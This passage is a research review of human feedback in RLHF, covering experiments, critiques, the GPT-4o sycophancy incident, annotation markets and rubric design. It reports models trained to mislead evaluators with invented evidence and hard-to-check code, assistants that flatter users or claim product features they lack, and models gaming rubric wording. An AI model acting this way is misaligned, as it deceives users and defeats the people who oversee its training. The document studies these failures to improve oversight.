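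General impressions also influenced how crowdworkers marked specific errors. When the researchers showed them an answer written for a different prompt, they marked more factual errors in it, although irrelevance doesn't make a statement false. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly found that evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, which could hide factual mistakes.

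Hosking and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality ratings. But these models differed in many ways besides RLHF.

### Training that raised approval but not accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate the same models before and after RLHF to isolate the effect of training. They distinguished three rewards: true correctness, which is what the developer wants; the human rating, given by an evaluator with limited time; and the training proxy, an automatic score that stands in for the human rating during training. If the proxy shares the evaluators' weaknesses, training may raise the human rating without improving correctness.

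The experiment had two tasks. In the reading task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a task-specific reward model, based on people's judgments of similar arguments, or a general one, based on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote solutions to algorithmic problems. The researchers rewarded it when a program passed its two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, an average of 34 per problem.

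Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading comprehension question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
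|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

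Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, depending on the task and reward, so a few easily fooled people didn't cause the overall increase. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

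The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself when it argued for a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed proxies caused the problem.

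Rushed labeling cannot be the whole explanation, because the people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. But unlimited time does little to help someone who lacks the information needed to check an answer, and the main criticism of the experiment concerns missing information.

### Objections to the training setup

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, not the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

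The model in training didn't see much of the passage either. The code cut passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 89% of the shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. A model that guessed on these and answered the rest perfectly would be right only about 56% of the time. The lack of improvement in correctness is weak evidence that RLHF favors persuasion over truth, because the model had little opportunity to become more accurate. In the critics' rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

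They then repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it stayed close to chance when they withheld the passage and kept the other changes. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the difference.

It is less clear whether the changes would have protected human evaluators, because the critics did not repeat the human study. They considered the problem solved if the proxy reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. But Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same, and a model whose accuracy stays close to chance could still become more persuasive. The critics also did not retrain the task-specific version. They found that the code for the programming task had cut off about a third of the problem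 descriptions and limited solution length, which may have encouraged dense programs, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect.

In a reply published with the criticism, Wen and colleagues defended the flawed rewards as part of the design. They had never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They argued that many developers shorten texts to save compute, and that withholding the passage imitates the situation of a busy evaluator who can't check a long document. The critics answered that the original paper mentions neither choice. The judges in the study it drew on also had aids such as a tool for verifying quotations, which kept a model from inventing quotations undetected.

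The reply also calls the experiment a "model organism", meaning a deliberately constructed example of a problem. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the criticism posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that the paper had presented its setup as natural. The objection is fair, and the experiment can't show how often ordinary RLHF makes a model misleading.

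The human results still support the narrower claim that a model can learn to persuade when feedback cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and that its persuasion also works on people who have more information than the reward model had. A layperson comparing two explanations of a drug interaction may be in a similar position to the reward model without the passage. Most annotators know more than that about most questions, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

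### Pleasing users who cannot check

A shopping experiment shows a similar effect in a model that had the relevant facts. In Liang, Hu and colleagues' *Machine Bullshit* (2025), an AI assistant advised customers who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G, but could see only the prices of three products. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or said nothing about the feature. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

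| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, 73% of the assistant's positive claims were justified before training and only 39% afterward. The researchers also estimated the assistant's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions. The results suggest that it had become less likely to report what it knew, rather than confused about the products. The model was small, like those of Wen and colleagues, so the figures may not apply to current assistants.

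In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an adviser that keeps misleading them. Participants first answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts on their own, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the consistently right one.

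Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. These participants were taking advice rather than labeling data, and the researchers had chosen difficult questions. In a preliminary test, people answered only 47% of these two-option questions correctly. Still, the result suggests that annotators will not become more skeptical just by seeing many wrong answers. Developers can mix in questions with known answers and tell annotators how they did, much as Stiennon and colleagues gave their annotators immediate feedback during training.

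### Answers that agree with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for flattery in existing training data. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' preferences, and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features. They then used a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The crowdworkers also favored truthful answers.

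The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time, partly because the correction didn't explain why the user was wrong. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

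Crowdworkers without internet access compared the endorsements with the fuller corrections. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who supposedly held these beliefs, so their mistakes are more likely to have come from a lack of knowledge than from a wish to have their own opinions confirmed.

Some kinds of flattery increased during reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model, while using that model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced others. In a harsher test, the researchers told a model to endorse misconceptions and used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked an answer endorsing them about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so only about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the answers corrected the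 user.

A later study at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separated warranted agreement from flattery. It used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

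| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the apparent preference for agreement therefore comes from cases where the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose users strongly preferred answers that supported invalid moral or interpersonal claims. This may be because they judge answers to their own prompts and favor those that take their side, but differences in the datasets' prompts and models could also explain it.

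Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak, but optimization can amplify a weak preference. In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, excluding ties. If they favored false agreement just as often and the answers differed in no other way, then by the earlier formula, training with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 would raise endorsement of false beliefs from 20% to about 90%. The small gap for invalid moral claims suggests that the real preference for false agreement is often weaker than 59%, at least among crowdworkers.

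Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. To avoid penalizing warranted agreement, a developer would need to know when the user is wrong, and annotators often don't know this on difficult questions.

Flattery has some causes that better annotators would not remove. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 finished models. AI judges can introduce the same bias during training. The researchers identified values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge favor flattery. Rubrics that emphasized these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played them down.

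### More time, practice and evidence

Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits, so their experiment doesn't show how much longer sessions would have helped. Results from OpenAI suggest that time alone is not enough. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors to review programs into which other contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code and consult manuals, but they still caught far fewer bugs than AI models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, then to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

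Search tools can help people who lack knowledge, as they seemed to do in the Skywork experiment. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of help works best for checking facts. Crowdworkers, who could use the internet, judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. On 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker's confidence was low, raters without AI help were right 69.3% of the time. Nine other groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's work.

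Showing raters search results with selected quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3%. This helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% unaided) and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right but lowered it significantly below the unaided level when the verdict was wrong, and these effects roughly canceled out. Showing arguments for both verdicts avoided the harm from wrong verdicts but did not help.

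The benefit of quotations is uncertain. Even if no kind of help had any effect, at least one of the nine comparisons would show a difference this large by chance nearly a fifth of the time. In a later round, when raters had more practice, quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence along with its reasoning lowered accuracy.

Practice may have helped more than any of the tools. Across the full set of 1,918 sentences, raters' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, although some of this may reflect which raters stayed in the pool. The paper's best result came from using the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and a majority vote of raters otherwise. This method was 89.3% accurate with unaided raters and 91.3% accurate with raters who saw quotations, but the unaided ratings came from the first round and the others from a later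 one. With unaided ratings from the last round, the method reached 90.3%, so practice may account for about half of the improvement.

### Critiques written by AI

An AI critique points out a possible mistake that an evaluator might not have looked for. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write such critiques. To create training data, contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, then ranked several critiques of each program. They could check the critiques against the inserted bugs, so a critique could not rank highly just by sounding knowledgeable.

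Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time when the programs contained naturally occurring mistakes. But AI critiques included invented bugs and trivial complaints much more often than human critiques did. Critiques that listed more problems tended to contain more real bugs but also more invented ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. They also removed some of the false complaints, though more remained than in critiques written without AI.

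The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who reviewed the answer agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The difference doesn't show how much critiques improve a person's judgment of the same answer, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Contractors may also have deferred to some critiques that were wrong.

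Bugs that a critic invents may cause evaluators to reject good answers. In most of the experiments on faulty checkers, false rejections did less harm than false acceptances, so a critic that reduces false acceptances could be worthwhile even if it increases false rejections. But McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the improved labels, and they warn that critiques could introduce their own consistent biases. For example, if a critic always objected to a legitimate programming style, training could teach the model to avoid that style.

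Combining critics can uncover more mistakes. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not count false alarms, so the pooled reports may contain many more complaints for a person to check.

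People often miss mistakes in an AI's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). Their reluctance to change their ratings limited both the damage from bad advice and the benefit of good advice.

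*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators checking AI-generated labels had a slight tendency to leave errors uncorrected, which saved them work. Those with less favorable attitudes toward AI were more accurate because they corrected more errors. A developer could pay annotators for each planted error they find, so that accepting the AI's suggestion is no longer the easiest way to earn money.

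### Which errors expertise prevents

Expertise should protect evaluators best against statements that contradict what they already know. Professional translators noticed mistakes that crowdworkers missed, and spotting some of the bugs that OpenAI's contractors overlooked required knowledge of libraries they had not used. But Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, and none of the other experiments here gave experts and laypeople the same convincing wrong answers, so it is unknown how much expertise protects evaluators.

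Fabricated evidence is harder to catch through knowledge alone. A pharmacist will probably notice a dangerous dose but may not know whether a cited trial exists or reported the result attributed to it. A pharmacist or a careful layperson could settle the question by looking up the trial. Similarly, any evaluator in the reading task could have identified the invented passages with a quotation checker.

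Even specialists may find omissions hard to notice, because nothing in the text draws attention to them. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 51% of the cases in which the AI judge reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those in which it missed something that was there. Specialists can still help by writing a checklist. For example, a physician can specify that an answer must include when to seek emergency care, and a layperson can check whether it does.

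Jones and colleagues found some evidence that knowledge makes people harder to mislead, though expertise may not stop an evaluator from preferring a supportive tone. The assistants were better at arguing for true answers than for false ones only when participants had been confident in their original answer. But people can be confident and wrong, so a developer should select annotators by testing their knowledge rather than asking how sure they are.

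## Evidence from deployed systems and from the market for annotation

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and knew the right answers. Companies that run commercial chatbots collect feedback from hundreds of millions of users and hire annotators whose income may depend on working fast. Few experiments reproduce either condition, so field evidence can reveal problems that experiments miss. But it seldom identifies the cause of those problems, because a company that changes its training usually keeps the details secret and rarely publishes a comparison with an otherwise identical model.

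### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and started withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

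ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

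A modest change in weights can have this effect. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an answer that endorses a user's false belief scores 1 point less than a correction on the main signal but 1.5 points more on user ratings. The endorsement scores 0.5 points less overall if ratings make up 20% of the total reward, but 0.25 points more if they make up 50%. Training begins to favor the endorsement once ratings make up more than 40%.

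OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and the users who got the update seemed to like it. The test relied on thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and usage patterns. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would do well on it, so the test was not an independent check on the new reward.

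Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It said behavior or personality problems could now block a launch even when measured results looked good, and that it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users. In the first account, it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in the feedback it used.

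The episode fits the theory that training amplifies a mild preference many annotators share. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a version of the model trained without the ratings. It wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also saw the memory feature worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

The episode is also weak evidence about expertise. OpenAI wanted to know whether replies were good for users, but a thumbs-up measures whether a reply pleased them, which users know better than any specialist. A physician rating replies to her own personal questions might well reward flattery too.

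### Deciding which users to trust

User feedback is still attractive because it costs almost nothing and users often understand their own questions better than a hired annotator would. Its other weakness is carelessness, since nobody pays users to choose carefully. Developers also can't easily slip test questions into users' conversations, but *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposed a way to identify careful users from their choices alone.

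The method applies when a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better. One answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Careful users should pick the stronger model's answer more often than not, while users who click at random will pick it half the time. In the formula

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

μ is how often a fully careful user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicking) to 1. An algorithm alternates between estimating how attentiveness varies across all users and estimating each user's own level.

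Suppose μ is 0.74, and 80% of users have an attentiveness of 0.98 while the rest have 0.2. Careful users then pick the stronger model about 74% of the time and careless ones about 55%. A user who picked it in 35 of 50 comparisons has about a 97% chance of being careful, but one who picked it in only 30 has a 38% chance.

The developer needs a separate estimate of μ because someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or mostly guessing if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons, which can help the developer interpret a very large number of free labels.

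The test used 400 simulated users who each judged 50 pairs of answers. A reward model supplied the careful choices, and the rest were random. Keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points in the four main comparisons. The method failed when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then made the same choices on average.

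Filtering could bring only a limited gain in these simulations. With the mix of users in the example, about 9% of all labels were wrong. By the earlier rule for random errors, the full 20,000 labels were as useful as about 13,600 clean ones, and the 16,000 from careful users were as useful as about 15,400. Filtering would matter more on a platform where most people click without reading.

The larger limitation is that the simulated users made only random errors. This kind of filter can't detect a preference that careful users share. If the stronger model were also the more flattering one, the filter would rate people who reward flattery highly and might discard those who object to it, so it would have offered little protection against the GPT-4o problem. It might also discard a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style.

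### Annotators who use chatbots

Paid annotators can be tempted to let a chatbot do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites an early estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues, from 2023, that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used such models for open-ended questions. The similar figures don't show that use has stayed level, because the first is an estimate of actual use and the second is self-reported.

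Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed responses written by AI. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. Velutharambath and colleagues think that some of those who hadn't noticed any AI responses missed them or never checked. Nine respondents reported using AI to fill in some of their answers to the survey itself.

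Most of the 44 had expected the problem and taken precautions, usually warnings and attention checks. To detect it, they relied mainly on AI-like writing and suspiciously fast completion, neither of which is proof. Only five used automatic detectors, which are also unreliable. Six of the 44 kept the suspect responses in their data without treating them differently.

The survey covered written responses, which leave some evidence of how the annotator produced them. Chatbot use is probably harder to notice in preference data, because a click on the better of two answers leaves almost no such evidence. No comparable measurement exists for annotators who label preference pairs for AI developers.

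Undisclosed chatbot use can improve individual labels but make the dataset worse. Suppose eleven annotators are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, so that their majority is right 92.2% of the time. If six of them start copying one chatbot that is right 80% of the time, those six always agree, so the majority vote is always the chatbot's answer and its accuracy falls to 80%. The annotators would also agree more often, which the developer might take as a sign of quality. In the Skywork experiment, where AI tools improved the labels, annotators used the tools openly and had to make the decision themselves.

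Specialists also use chatbots in their annotation work. For *You Could Be Next*, a March 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. One was a retail expert whose job was to write requests that an AI model could not handle. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked chatbots how to make her requests harder, and asked another chatbot to make the result sound human.

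The data companies forbid this, and their staff described filtering out AI-written material as a constant battle. Developers have often trained models successfully on AI labels, so the companies' worry that AI-generated data makes models worse is too broad. But a developer who pays for a retail expert's knowledge and gets a chatbot's has paid far too much, and may also be training its model on the mistakes it hired the expert to correct.

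### The move toward specialists

Dzieza traces the demand for specialists to the industry's fear, more than a year before he wrote, that progress would level off. Chatbots trained on ratings had learned to sound intelligent but were too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. AI companies therefore spent billions of dollars on having professionals write detailed standards that could serve as tests in other fields.

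Mercor, one of the main suppliers of annotators, began in 2023 as a recruiting platform that matched foreign engineers with technology companies. It changed course after AI developers kept asking it for professionals. In 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors that year, about 80% of them in the United States. Crowdwork platforms have changed too. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Readers can therefore no longer infer much about annotators from the name of the platform that supplied them.

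Credentials do not always show that a person's knowledge has been tested. Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees, but a history degree does not qualify someone to judge a drug dosage. Other companies have recruited chefs, private detectives, archivists and rental clerks. One advertisement sought an expert in North American teenage humor who could explain jokes in clear, logical language.

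The work has also become more elaborate than choosing between two answers. In what Mercor calls "world-building", teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants act as a real office and produce a hundred or more documents for an invented project, such as a mining company's plan to enter the data-center business. Another team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model fails. One participant recalled spending 16 hours a day on the documents several days in a row.

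### Advertised and actual pay

Most published pay figures come from job advertisements. AITraining.jobs scans platforms' job boards every hour. Its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, based on 3,262 rates on 49 platforms. One of the site's listings, *Social Work & Community Services Professional (Domain Expert)*, gives a median of $80 for work in law, medicine and finance.

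Pay rates for similar work vary widely between platforms. The following figures, from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* for December 4, 2026, compare the platforms with the highest and lowest median rates in each field.

| Field | Highest median per hour | Lowest median per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
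| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of the difference arises because platforms hire in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, Surge AI's median for law, medicine and finance combined was $300, compared with $24 at Volga Partners. The jobs may differ in difficulty or required experience, but a developer can't assume that a label costing twelve times as much is much more accurate.

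The highest pay rates in the news are for particular openings. In October 2026, PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers. Bloomberg had earlier reported rates of up to $1,000 an hour at Surge AI for startup chief executives and venture capitalists, according to Slashdot's summary, *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

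Contractors' earnings are much less clear. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) puts Mercor's average at $110 an hour in October 2026 but gives no source, and notes that listings don't show how consistently contractors can find paid hours. According to the earlier Bloomberg report, Mercor was paying out more than $1.5 million a day, and about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week, according to the company. That comes to roughly $350 per person per week, or a little over three hours at $110. The figures date from different months, and a few people may do most of the work, but most of these contractors clearly don't earn $110 an hour full-time.

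Interruptions are one reason. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler reports that companies hired and fired her on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. One of Dzieza's interviewees lost a project two days after starting it and later did harder work for $8 an hour less. Another, a television writer, turned off the timer while he read instructions, and again whenever he exceeded the time limit, to look faster. Someone who logs 30 hours at $100 an hour and works another 10 unpaid earns $75 an hour.

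These conditions matter for label quality. Workers who need the next task have reason to hurry, and managers removed people who took too long. Almost Social (2026) quotes a passage in which workers who had received tasks in the evening exchanged tips on staying awake. A tired specialist makes more random errors, and one who relies on a chatbot may introduce systematic ones. But this evidence comes from workers' own accounts, many of them about one company, and nobody has measured how the time limits affected accuracy.

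The hourly wage is only part of the developer's cost. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms as intermediaries between the worker and the AI company, and these platforms presumably charge more than they pay out. Developers also pay for reviewers and for work they later discard.

High spending on specialists shows that developers believe the work is valuable, and they may have private experiments that support this belief. It doesn't show how much the work improves their models. An attorney's rate depends largely on what attorneys can earn elsewhere. Developers may also hire specialists because AI models can now do most of the easier labeling, or because their competitors are hiring them. Under these conditions, developers could keep hiring specialists for a long time before anyone knew whether a cheaper alternative would have worked as well.

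### Rubrics written by experts

An expert who compares two answers gives the developer one label, but an AI model can use a rubric written by the expert to grade every answer the language model gives to that task during training. Dzieza describes a chain of workers in which some write a rubric for a request and others grade the rubric. Others write an ideal answer that satisfies it, or explain each step toward that answer in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud. People also apply rubrics themselves. Mercor's contractors, for example, grade an AI system's draft of a financial memo or legal brief.

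Having physicians write rubrics can cost much less than having them grade each answer. In the medical rubric experiment by Lyu and colleagues, physicians worked for 632 hours on rubrics for 7,034 questions. At $180 an hour, the highest platform median for medicine in December 2026, this would cost about $114,000, or $16 per rubric. If the language model writes 100 answers to each question during training, the physicians' share of the cost falls to 16 cents per graded answer. At the same rate, a physician who spent five minutes grading each answer would cost $15 per answer.

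Studies from 2025 and 2026 generally found that training with rubrics improves models, and that rubrics people wrote or revised usually worked somewhat better than AI-written ones. But none of the studies compared experts' rubrics with those of careful laypeople who had the same references, so the value of expertise remains uncertain.

A rubric can fail by omitting something important. Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine has ten criteria worth one point each, and none of them concerns the maximum dose. An answer with a safe dose meets seven criteria, and a more thorough answer with a dangerous dose meets nine. Training will favor the dangerous answer, which scores 0.9 against 0.7 for the safe one. Adding a criterion that deducts five points for an unsafe dose would reduce the dangerous answer's score to 0.4. But the expert has to anticipate the mistake to write that criterion,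 and a model in training may make mistakes that nobody anticipated.

A model can also satisfy the wording of a criterion without doing what the expert intended. If the rubric gives a point for advice on when to seek emergency care, the model may add the same paragraph to every answer, even when the user asks about a mild headache. An AI grader that looks only for the advice will keep awarding the point. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* addresses this by adding criteria during training, based on comparisons between the current model's answers and a reference model's.

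Reusing a rubric also repeats its mistakes. If a physician mislabels one preference pair, other labels will probably outweigh the error, but if the same physician writes a wrong threshold into a rubric, the grader applies it to all 100 answers to that question. Unrelated errors in different rubrics can still average out, but a misconception common among physicians, or a flaw in the template that all the writers used, will not.

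Finally, a rubric can include only what its author can put into words. A lawyer can list the clauses a contract needs more easily than the qualities that make an argument convincing. The expert in teenage humor would have found it even harder to write a rubric. When qualities are hard to describe, direct comparisons between answers may capture more of what the expert knows than a rubric does.

### How to spend $100,000

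A simple budget with illustrative numbers shows when specialists are worth their price. A developer with $100,000 can buy either 100,000 crowd labels at $1 each, 70% of them correct, or 5,000 expert labels at $20 each, 85% of them correct. At $80 an hour, $20 pays for 15 minutes of an expert's time.

If all errors are independent, a label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² of a clean one, as in the earlier rule. A crowd label is therefore worth 0.16 of a clean label and an expert label 0.49, so one expert label is worth about 3.1 crowd labels. For the same money, the crowd provides the equivalent of 16,000 clean labels and the experts 2,450. Experts would be the better choice only if they charged less than $3.06 per label. An expert who never made a mistake would have to charge less than $6.25 per label.

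Discarded work raises the true price of crowd labels. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which tested whether people and language models can tell if "they" refers to one person or several, the researchers had to disregard 23 of 41 crowdworkers. This raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33, while the same number from locally recruited students cost $68.75. The students also seemed more accurate than crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English (80.8% compared with 68.5%), but the sample was too small to establish this. With the same rate of waste, a $1 crowd label would effectively cost $2.28 and the break-even price for an expert label would rise to $6.98, but crowd labels would still be the better value.

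The result changes if most crowdworkers are wrong about the same 9% of items. Suppose the model must learn which answer is better for each of 1,000 equally common kinds of question, and it learns whichever answer most labels favor. On 90 kinds, a misconception leads 70% of crowdworkers to choose the wrong answer. On the other 910, they are right 74% of the time, which keeps their overall accuracy at about 70%. Experts are right 85% of the time on every kind. The table gives the share of kinds on which the trained model prefers the right answer.

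| Budget | Crowd with independent errors | Crowd with a shared wrong view on 9% | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 90% | 87% | 68% |
| $100,000 | Nearly 100% | 91% | 97% |
| $1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | 91% | Nearly 100% |

With $10,000, the developer can buy only 500 expert labels, which leaves half of the kinds with no label, so the crowd is much better. With $100,000, the developer can buy 100 crowd labels for each kind. These remove almost all the random errors, but the model is still wrong on the 90 kinds where most crowdworkers are wrong. Another $900,000 of crowd labels would not correct any of them, whereas five expert labels per kind, which also cost $100,000, are enough to do better.

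The break-even price is therefore much higher than the $3.06 found when all errors were independent. If every kind gets the same number of labels, experts need three per kind to beat the crowd's 91%. The developer can afford this if an expert label costs no more than about $33, or $333 with a budget of $1 million. Cheaper crowd labels would hardly change these limits, because the crowd has already reached its ceiling.

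The 9% figure is close to the 9.2% of MultiPref items on which experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners, but that dataset doesn't show which group was right or how much of the difference came from expertise. Experts can share mistakes too. If most experts were wrong on 3% of the kinds, with the same overall accuracy, their result for $100,000 would fall from 97% to about 95%. They would still beat the crowd, but their results would now have a ceiling too.

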